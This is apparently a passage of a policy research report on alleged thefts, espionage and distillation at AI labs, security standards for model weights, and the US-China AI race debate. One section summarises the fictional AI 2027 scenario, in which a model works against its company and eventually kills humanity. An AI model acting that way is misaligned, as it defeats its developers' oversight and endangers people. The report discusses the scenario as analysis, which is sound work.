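The *Journal* attributes both disputes to engineers' frequent moves between employers and draws no conclusion about China from them. A method that moves from xAI to OpenAI doesn't bring Chinese models any closer to American ones, and it may increase the American lead if OpenAI makes better use of it. The leak does make the secret harder to keep from anyone, including China, because more people know it, but nobody quoted in the article makes that argument. The article separately mentions that Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals as a vulnerability.

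### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

In October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American authorities had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been in a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), and had allegedly passed information to Beijing. The Korea Times' *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the claims. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on 12 November. He later told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and denied ever giving her confidential information (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's board reinstated him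 on 23 November and said it was confident that his return "poses no national security risk". *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board relied on input from senior American officials, that President Trump took credit for the decision, and that the company's own investigation was still open. Guo Jiakun, for China's Foreign Ministry, called the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to the state-run Global Times. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China but said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

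### Who was thought to benefit

The four cases of insiders taking or recording company information are alike in some ways, but officials and companies dealt with them very differently.

| Case | Conduct | Suspected beneficiary | How others treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Google | Copied confidential files (proven) | Himself and his company in China; prosecutors added the Chinese state | Theft and espionage charges; the FBI spoke of a race |
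| Alfozan and OpenAI | Recorded private meetings (alleged) | Unknown; prosecutors cite Saudi contacts | A recording charge; officials spoke of national security |
| xAI's former engineer | Took confidential files (alleged) | OpenAI | A civil suit |
| Apple and OpenAI | Hired employees who brought confidential files (alleged) | An American competitor | Civil litigation |

The case most similar to Ding's is that of the engineer whom xAI sued. Each allegedly took his employer's files to use in the same industry. The most obvious difference is the suspected beneficiary. Ding's case came to be used as evidence of a contest between countries, while the xAI case remained a dispute between two California companies.

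That doesn't prove that officials applied a double standard. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing, where an American civil court would have had little power over him. Such a court has much more power over an engineer who moves to another company in San Francisco, so xAI had a workable remedy without the FBI. Prosecutors also had a lot of evidence against Ding. The risk that a foreign government could use a company's technology for its armed forces or spies is a good reason to treat some thefts more seriously, but only where the evidence connects the theft to that government. In Ding's case, the judge found that the evidence did not show such a connection for the period of the charges.

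The Alfozan case fits the pattern less well. Officials invoked national security before they had named any beneficiary, and the country in question was Saudi Arabia, whose officials OpenAI was openly meeting. So an AI theft can become a national-security case even when China isn't the suspect. A foreign connection may be enough, although the use of the room would have worried investigators even if the accused had been American. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

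News reports can continue to describe a case as theft for a foreign country when the evidence doesn't support it. The *Journal* article on Alfozan says that the former Google engineer in an earlier case was convicted of stealing secrets "and giving the material to China". The trial coverage describes no such handover, and Chhabria had thrown out the espionage convictions nearly two months before. The article would lead readers to think that Alfozan's arrest followed a proven case of Chinese spying at an AI company.

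### The four checks applied to these cases

Only the Nvidia allegation clearly became an argument about the race with China. After Huang and Nvidia's general counsel testified to House committees, Moolenaar said the company had shown a disregard for national security that "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The Senate hearing was titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The investigations were still under way when the chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that national security had been jeopardised. Patel and Clayton mentioned the Alfozan case when speaking about national security, but the coverage quotes neither of them connecting it to China. The suits involving xAI and Apple seem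 to have played no part in the argument.

The coverage mentions no law or order that followed Alfozan's arrest. The Nvidia affair had more visible consequences. Megaspeed was added to the Entity List less than four weeks after the *Times* report, and Nvidia created a compliance chief, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Two bills to tighten controls on chips have support from both parties. But suspicion of Megaspeed predated the scandal. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) cites a government statement that Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The publicity may have hastened the Entity List designation without causing it.

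Moolenaar had been making the same argument about China for at least a year and a half. More surprisingly, Huang made it too, writing in his statement to the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition" and presenting Nvidia's dominance as a way to do so. He and the senators questioning him agreed that there was a race, but disagreed about whether Nvidia had endangered the American lead.

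The proven facts support much less than that. If prosecutors are right about the recordings, an employee was able to record private meetings at OpenAI for weeks, and the company needed better checks on its meeting rooms. The case is not evidence about China, and so far is only weak evidence about Saudi Arabia. The chip smuggling that Huang acknowledged is relevant to China, because it means export controls have failed to stop some chips. But somebody bought those chips, and the purchases don't show that anyone obtained Nvidia's designs or an AI lab's secrets.

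## Calls to secure the labs, and which losses they would have prevented

People who call for tighter security at AI companies usually worry most about model weights, but nobody is known to have taken a frontier lab's weights in any of these cases. People took, or allegedly took, chip designs, internal discussions, private conversations and the model answers that companies sell to customers. The main security proposals of 2024 and 2025 made little use of actual cases.

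### RAND's five security levels

The most detailed proposal is RAND's May 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each group that should usually stop it. Each level includes all the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access only to what a job requires |
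| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
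| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for serving customers; eight layers |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks to a company that has only reached SL2. SL4 covers operations that the leading countries can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the few they give top priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

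The limit on outgoing data protects weights because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. But Ding's 1,255 documents, if they averaged a megabyte each, would take about 21 minutes at that rate. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data.

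RAND cited the Meta and Mistral leaks to show that model weights can get out. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights and supported most of them with examples of attacks on other kinds of targets, such as Operation Aurora, in which hackers compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies. These attacks are good evidence that skilled hackers can get into well-defended companies, but they don't show how often anyone has tried to steal an AI model.

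### From Altman's op-ed to the AI Action Plan

In a *Washington Post* op-ed on 25 July 2024, Sam Altman called for an American-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he wanted companies and the government to quickly develop defences against hackers who might steal model weights and training data. He also asked for many more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI itself needed, and for clearer rules on exports and foreign investment.

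Fortune (2024) reports that Altman cited Putin's remark about ruling the world and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Neither outlet quotes any mention of a theft, although the breach of OpenAI's forum had been public for three weeks. That breach would have been a poor example of the theft of model weights anyway.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of October 2024, covered more of what companies had lost. It made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services and so maintain the country's lead. It gave officials 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly disrupt or compromise. It also told the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or hardware advances. In a fact sheet, the White House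 called spying on foreign operations against the AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and said agencies would give developers timely warnings.

The memorandum's section on foreign threats lists insiders and advanced hacking among the methods competitors have used, but it cites no incident, even though a grand jury had indicted Ding seven months earlier. Officials may have had classified examples in mind.

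Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* against trying to protect labs from a superpower. Eric Schmidt had earlier chaired the NSCAI. The three wanted companies to be able to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who might release weights for ideological reasons, which is roughly RAND's SL3. Protection against the most capable states could take years, they wrote, and American companies would lose many of the foreign researchers they depend on. Leopold Aschenbrenner had concluded nearly the opposite from the same difficulty, and wanted the government to step in.

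Hendrycks and colleagues feared the public release of model weights more than their theft by a rival power. If weights that could help someone make a biological weapon became public, nobody could recall them. They wanted governments to agree to prohibit the release of models with expert-level knowledge of viruses. Their advice to companies ranged from closing the blinds during internal presentations to announcing that the weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, so that a thief would hesitate to use them.

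They also described a hypothetical researcher who visits an adversarial country and is pressured to disclose confidential ideas before being allowed to leave. Their section on information security cites no actual theft.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under President Trump, has "Winning the Race" on its cover. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's commitment to help companies protect themselves against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The plan also calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. Steptoe notes that the plan followed criminal charges over alleged thefts, but Steptoe makes that connection itself, and the passages it quotes from the plan don't mention any case.

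### What the companies did

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard into effect, which is mainly meant to make model weights harder to steal. Among other things, Anthropic required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It did not design the standard to stop states that single out the company. About a week before the release, it had amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. This was a large exception, since RAND's experts had generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

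OpenAI's measures covered more kinds of secret. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had sped up an existing security clampdown after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI restricted which staff could know about new algorithms and products, kept some technology on offline computers, and used fingerprint scans to control access to some areas. These measures protect files and methods, but they would not stop an outsider from collecting a model's answers, as OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of doing.

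By the autumn of 2026, the labs were also preparing for spies who might target their staff and offices. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had recruited people from American intelligence to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents needed approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

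Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. This suggests a real problem but not necessarily espionage, since North Korean IT workers, for example, have used false identities at many American companies to earn a salary.

OpenAI had begun warning employees about spies before Alfozan's arrest, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. In one training scenario, a stranger at a playground befriends an employee who is there with a child, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

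This training helps when an outsider approaches an employee. It would have done little to stop Ding or, if the allegations are true, Alfozan, because the threat in each case was the employee. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, told the *Journal* that companies traditionally verify people's identity and then trust what they do, so they can miss threats that develop later. Ding had worked at Google for more than two years before the first upload listed in the charges.

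Outsiders know little about how well the labs' defences work. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She said no company had stated this publicly, so the estimate is her own judgement. The labs may also have improved since. If she was right, most labs had not yet reached the level at which a company should be able to stop an insider.

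### What each case would have needed

| Case | What was taken | Controls that could help | Their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Employees' discussions of new technology | Stronger logins, smaller discussion groups | Nobody has said publicly how the hacker got in |
| Ding and Google | Designs for chips, machines and software | Fewer people with access, alerts on uploads to private accounts | Some engineers need the files for their work |
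| Distillation campaigns (alleged) | Models' answers and written reasoning | Identity checks, shared detection, hidden reasoning | Resellers can open new accounts |
| Alfozan and OpenAI (alleged) | Private conversations | Searches for devices, limits on who can enter a room | People in the meeting can record it |
| xAI's and Apple's disputes with OpenAI (alleged) | Confidential files | Checks on downloads by departing staff, lawsuits | Staff still remember what they learned |
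| Nvidia chips smuggled into China | The chips themselves | Export inspections, chips that report their location | Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad |

Securing the model weights would not have prevented any of these losses. Ding copied engineering documents, and the forum hacker did not reach the models. Distillation requires only the model's answers to questions, which a company cannot withhold entirely and still sell its product.

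RAND's programme would still have helped in some of the cases, because it includes general security as well as measures to protect weights. For example, SL1 includes limiting access to what each job requires. If the files Ding took were as widely accessible as his lawyers claimed, Google could have greatly reduced the risk without the expensive measures at SL4 or SL5.

Google also had the information to catch Ding earlier, since its own network records showed the uploads. An alert at the time would have been more useful than a longer record. But designing an alert that caught the uploads might have been hard, because Ding had disguised where the files came from and used a Google Cloud account, which may have looked less suspicious than another company's service.

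The forum breach is also an argument for ordinary security. If the hacker was a private individual, as OpenAI's executives believed, the relevant defences are those of SL1 and SL2. A company that one person can break into should put those defences in place before it prepares for the full effort of a foreign intelligence service.

RAND counted distillation among its 38 ways to steal a model. At SL3 it suggested monitoring for malicious queries and limiting the number of queries a customer can make with the same login. Such a limit would probably achieve little, judging by Anthropic's figures from February 2026, since 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account. At the peak of OpenAI's July case, each user made fewer than four of the suspicious requests on average. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop ordinary customers, so providers have to identify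 linked accounts.

Identity checks would make large numbers of false accounts more expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such checks for a different purpose, to let genuine virologists use a model's more dangerous abilities while keeping terrorists out. They also wanted AI chips to detect which country they were in from signal delays and shut down in the wrong one. That could make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

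### The case for guarding weights anyway

Supporters of strong weight security can reply that a theft may have happened unnoticed. RAND reported that most advanced hacking groups, such as those working for states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Known cases are therefore a biased sample that overrepresents careless thieves. Google noticed Ding only after he uploaded files from China. Companies can also keep a loss secret, as OpenAI did with the forum breach for more than a year. An intelligence agency that stole weights and ran them privately would leave even less for outsiders to find. So the lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, but the difficulty of detecting a theft isn't evidence that China already has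 them.

Labs also have good reason to act before the first theft. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but has no such remedy for a copied file. The loss will matter more as models become more capable, and RAND expected some of the strongest measures to take years to put in place.

This argument is sound, but it depends on what future models will be able to do and what states can steal. Ding's files and the distillation campaigns add little support for it. They are better evidence for spending on access controls and customer checks. RAND itself warned that defences against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps in another.

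### What security costs in hiring and openness

The strictest measures would be hardest on foreign researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these researchers would send many of them abroad, possibly to the competitors the measures were meant to hold back. The Biden White House recognised this problem in its memorandum, which ordered more protection against foreign spies but also told agencies to look for ways to speed up visas for skilled AI workers.

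Some of the milder proposals also carry risks for employees. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to loosen the legal limits on background checks, though those limits exist partly to prevent discrimination. After the failed prosecution of Anming Hu, Chinese-born researchers have reason to worry about how companies would use that freedom. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that the government and AI companies share information about employees fired as high security risks. One company's contested decision, such as OpenAI's firing of Aschenbrenner over a leak he disputes, might then make a person unemployable at every other AI company.

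Inside the companies, secrecy hinders research. Some of RAND's experts said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell drastically, perhaps to a few dozen. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought better software could ease this conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. That would help protect weights but not ideas, because colleagues who discuss an idea learn it.

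OpenAI hides its models' written reasoning partly to make distillation harder, but this also prevents customers and independent researchers from checking how a model reached its answer. By contrast, multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that most of the leading Chinese models are free to download. Anyone can study or build on them, and their developers don't need to guard the weights.

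## Whether the incidents changed the argument about a race with China

Most people who cited these incidents in arguments about a race with China had already been making the same arguments. The distillation reports of 2026 come closest to an exception, because they gave the US government a more detailed accusation and led to official documents about it. No published study seems to have measured how much any one incident changed what people said, and several other things were pushing the debate in the same direction during the same months.

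### The cases side by side

| Case | Did people cite it by name? | What changed afterwards? | Had they said the same before? | Do the established facts support the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum breach | Yes, from July 2024 | No visible policy | Yes | No link to China |
| Ding and Google | Yes, including the FBI | Sanctions on five Chinese companies | Yes | Theft, yes; theft for Beijing, no |
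| DeepSeek R1 | Yes, very widely | Tighter chip controls, perhaps for other reasons | Mostly | A close competitor, yes; copying, not shown in 2025 |
| Distillation reports, 2026 | Yes | A memorandum, a bill and a diplomatic cable | Mostly | Disguised collection, largely; espionage, no |
| Alfozan and OpenAI | Yes, but not about China | No visible policy | Not applicable | No link to China |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Yes | Entity List designation, perhaps sooner | Yes | Chip smuggling, yes; stolen secrets, no |
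| xAI's and Apple's disputes with OpenAI | No | No visible policy | Not applicable | Nobody used them this way |

Of these cases, only Ding's has led to a conviction, so it ought to be the strongest evidence. But no court finding now supports the FBI's claim that he stole for China's government. The Justice Department is appealing.

The fourth column has a "yes" or a "mostly" for every incident that people cited in the argument about China. The incidents may still have had an effect, because people who have warned of a threat for years may persuade many more people after an incident. To find out, researchers would have to count what people said before and after.

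### Studies of race language

Several researchers have counted or coded how people talk about AI, but their studies don't fit this question well. CSET's count is the closest in method, but it covers articles only through 2019, before the earliest of these cases, Ding's, began in May 2022.

Nguyen et al. examined 3,055 news texts from *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, using human coders and a dictionary-based program. *The Washington Post* appeared more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. The study compares two newspapers rather than one newspaper's coverage before and after an event.

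*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) is larger and covers the right years. It used language models and related methods to infer the lesson of each of 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in North America, the Middle East, China and India. North American stories stressed caution more than innovation or collaboration, a pattern strongly associated with the region's generally more negative news. But a story's lesson isn't the same as its framing, since a reporter can describe a race with China to urge either caution or speed.

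The best source for statements to the government is the White House's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, which drew 10,068 responses between 6 February and 15 March 2025. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a Google model to discard 485 responses as unserious or too vague and assign each of the rest up to two of six worldviews. In an initial comparison, that model and an OpenAI model agreed on the worldview about 85 per cent of the time. Technology companies emphasised American leadership and global competitiveness, while civil society groups were more concerned with trust, rights and copyright.

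The labels can't be used to count race language, because the instructions to the model split it between two of them. The instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical phrase of an "accelerationist", but a commenter who talked about a global AI race was supposed to be labeled a "national security hawk". All the comments also came after R1, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

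In one comment, Anthropic tied theft directly to the contest with China, warning that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". The company was describing something that had not happened, and it already supported the controls.

Congress has been studied less rigorously. The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* used Claude, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, to search for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member's focus on China from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning that China was the only motive the member gave. Members of both parties often brought up China, and the most conservative were the most likely to focus on it exclusively. Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members. The post calls the scores noisy, and they cover only one point in time.

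Two other works examine the language qualitatively. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds a theme it calls AI nationalism, which tied the technology to American business and democracy and made it harder to criticise. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks review academic and policy writing and conclude that the framing came largely from treating AI as a matter of national security. Neither work tries to isolate the effect of a theft.

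Some informal evidence also suggests that the argument about a race no longer depended on incidents. *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the phrase had become so routine that Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried it was losing force. Members of Congress used it to support coal power, faster permits, critical-mineral refineries and tighter limits on chip exports. None of the lawmakers quoted in the article mentioned a theft, a breach or distillation, although Anthropic had published its first detailed accusations seven weeks earlier. One reporter's selection of quotes is thin evidence, however, and two days later a House committee held a hearing on that very subject.

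#### What a better study would need

To isolate an incident's effect, researchers would need dated statements from long before and after it, preferably by the same people, since an election changes who is speaking. They would have to measure talk of a race with China as a share of all statements about AI, because the total grew so much after ChatGPT. They would also need to compare this with what the same politicians said about China and another subject, such as quantum computing, to separate the incident's effect from a general hardening of attitudes towards China.

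Coding statements about the race would be difficult. Beall (2025) told the House China committee that the United States was in two AI races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and another to superintelligence. A theft could affect talk about only one of them, so coders would have to distinguish the two races from each other and from the contest between American companies. They would also have to record whether the speaker named the incident.

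Some of the cases would suit such a study fairly well. The OpenAI breach happened in early 2023 but became public only on 4 July 2024, so any effect on public debate should begin on the later date. In Ding's case, the judge's ruling of 20 August 2026 weakened the evidence. If people treat incidents as evidence, fewer should have cited his case as Chinese espionage after that ruling. R1 would be the hardest to study because DeepSeek released it on the day of Trump's inauguration, when American AI policy was about to change anyway.

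### Other causes of the race talk

The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, before any of these cases became public. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, consultant Paul Triolo describes how a general concern about misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern about China in particular. American policy then aimed both to help American companies reach AGI and to slow China down. Every strong Chinese model therefore became a test of whether the policy worked, whether or not copying was involved.

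Forecasts of AGI gave officials another reason to think in terms of a race. Transformer reports that three ideas spread in Washington after ChatGPT came out: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepts all three will see a race even if every American lab is secure.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. R1 was released two months later, so it cannot have prompted the recommendation. The OpenAI breach and Ding's indictment were already public, so the dates don't rule out some influence from them. On 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release, President Biden said in his farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*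 (2025).

Companies had also promoted the idea for years. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that since the mid-2010s, industry has used the arms-race idea mainly to resist regulation.

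The more recent examples date from the same period as the incidents. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on testing powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests such as looser copyright rules for training data. On 21 January 2025, one day after R1's release and six days before the market fell, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". R1 was probably not the reason for the advertisement, since newspapers need time to prepare one.

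Lobbying explains why some people repeated the claim, but not whether it was true. Anthropic cited competition with China in asking for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia cited it in asking for looser ones. Transformer's article isn't an independent check on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of race claims, because its author co-wrote the underlying paper with him. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research and fellowships that shaped Biden's policy.

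The remaining cause, the quality of Chinese models, is probably the hardest to separate from the incidents. R1 was both a strong Chinese model and the subject of a copying allegation, so the allegation alone can't explain its effect on the debate. Columbia Journalism Review notes that much of the coverage treated R1's release as a story about geopolitics.

### Opposite conclusions from the same incidents

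#### Go faster

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After DeepSeek released R1, he said Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI because the order restricted American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should take priority over regulation.

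Sacks was right that a long delay could use up a short lead. But speed is a poor response to copying, because when an American lab releases a better model, distillers can collect better answers from it, and some of the extra progress goes to the competitor as well. How much depends on how well the lab keeps distillers out.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit long concerned about AI risk, raised a further objection in an episode of its podcast in autumn 2026. It argued that if every month counts, it is strange to let China have more American chips, yet Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. It also cited a *New York Times* finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved.

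Sacks has an argument for both positions. To him, winning means the world runs on American technology, and he would rather have Chinese developers depend on American chips than learn to do without them. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, argued similarly at the Axios event, though she agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls. Dario Amodei said there that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". They disagree partly about what the race is for. Chip sales help Americans win customers but can shorten their lead in building the most capable model.

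#### Secure the labs and spend the lead on safety

The best-known version of this argument is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Later that year, when the main Chinese project is only about two months behind, the company finds signs that a newer model is working against it. In one ending the company presses on and the AI eventually kills humanity, and in the other the company slows down and builds a safer system.

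The theft matters in the story because it leaves the company little time to stop and check. The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence that such a theft is likely, but it does explain why someone who mainly fears AI itself, rather than China, might want the weights kept secure.

Amodei has moved towards this view, or at least now stresses it more. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a group of allied democracies to scale up quickly while denying their rivals chips. In September 2026, within days of Anthropic's report on seven Chinese labs, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on their pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

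The two essays are compatible if chip controls and tighter security give the labs extra time and the labs use it for pacing. But nothing obliges a company to do that. A lab that has stopped its leaks could just as well use the extra months to get further ahead, and its investors might prefer that.

#### Don't race for a lead that can't be kept

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese labs will follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the United States couldn't keep a monopoly on the atomic bomb. The writer sees no finish line and would rather talk about winning "the AI future", but allows for one exception, if superintelligence immediately gives its owner a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner expected something close to that, which is why he thought even a few months' lead mattered so much. They therefore disagree more about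 what superintelligence would do than about security or China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts the premise that China is in this race at all. Transformer quotes his phrase "dangerous fiction" and gives evidence for his view. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not pooled computing power for a single large effort. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

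This is good evidence about the Chinese government's priorities, or at least its published ones, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies. Several of their chief executives have said they want to build AGI, and if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, the companies went to great trouble to match the best American models. But an ambitious company copying Claude's answers doesn't show that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that American race talk could persuade Beijing to start. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

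#### Slow down, because China depends on American technology

80,000 Hours uses the distillation reports to argue for the opposite of what Sacks wanted. By its account, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months based on computing power alone. 80,000 Hours says distillation accounts for the difference, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between the two countries' models. That would help Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips.

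Much of the hardware is American too. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies get access to them through legal purchases, smuggling and, above all, rented data centres abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases holding 15 hard drives each to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Enforcement sometimes works. After Malaysia started requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

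So if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have fewer new answers to copy, and if Washington also restricted their access to chips, they would struggle to take the lead on their own. This argument answers Sacks better than saying that safety matters more than winning, but it probably gives distillation too much credit. The six and a half months between the two estimates could also reflect better engineering, which 80,000 Hours itself praises in DeepSeek's work.

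The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas computing, issued after the episode, partly tests the argument. The department will review existing operators' licence requests case by case, according to VOA, so how much computing power Chinese companies lose will depend on its decisions. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese-made systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will have less room to slow down than 80,000 Hours suggests.

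#### Compete for researchers

Some members of Congress drew a conclusion about immigration rather than security or speed. Quaggin's *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead* reports a hearing at which lawmakers and experts accused China of buying what technology it could and stealing the rest. They also warned that American immigration and research policies could be holding back innovation. Representative André Carson said that China wanted American technology because it was better, and that it was better partly because of immigrants. He said that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States are originally from China. Mahmood, testifying to the House China committee, wanted new government offices staffed with AI talent to carry out the President's mandate for "AI dominance". Carson's view conflicts with the strictest security measures, which would exclude many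 of the people he wanted to welcome.

### An illustration: a six-month lead and a three-month delay

A simple calculation shows where some of these positions differ. The numbers are invented, except for the six-month lead, which is close to current estimates. American labs start six months ahead, leaks of all kinds shorten that lead by zero, two or five months, and the labs may then pause for three months to make a new system safer. In the third column, Chinese labs continue at full speed during the pause, while in the fourth they work at half speed because they have fewer American chips and no newer answers from American models to copy.

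| Months lost to leaks | Lead with no delay | Lead after the delay | Lead after the delay, with Chinese labs at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| 5 | 1 month | 2 months behind | Half a month behind |

If there are no leaks, or only small ones, the American labs can accept the delay and still be one to three months ahead. Someone who accepts those figures can oppose the delay only by arguing that this lead is too short, and would have to explain what the labs would use the additional months for.

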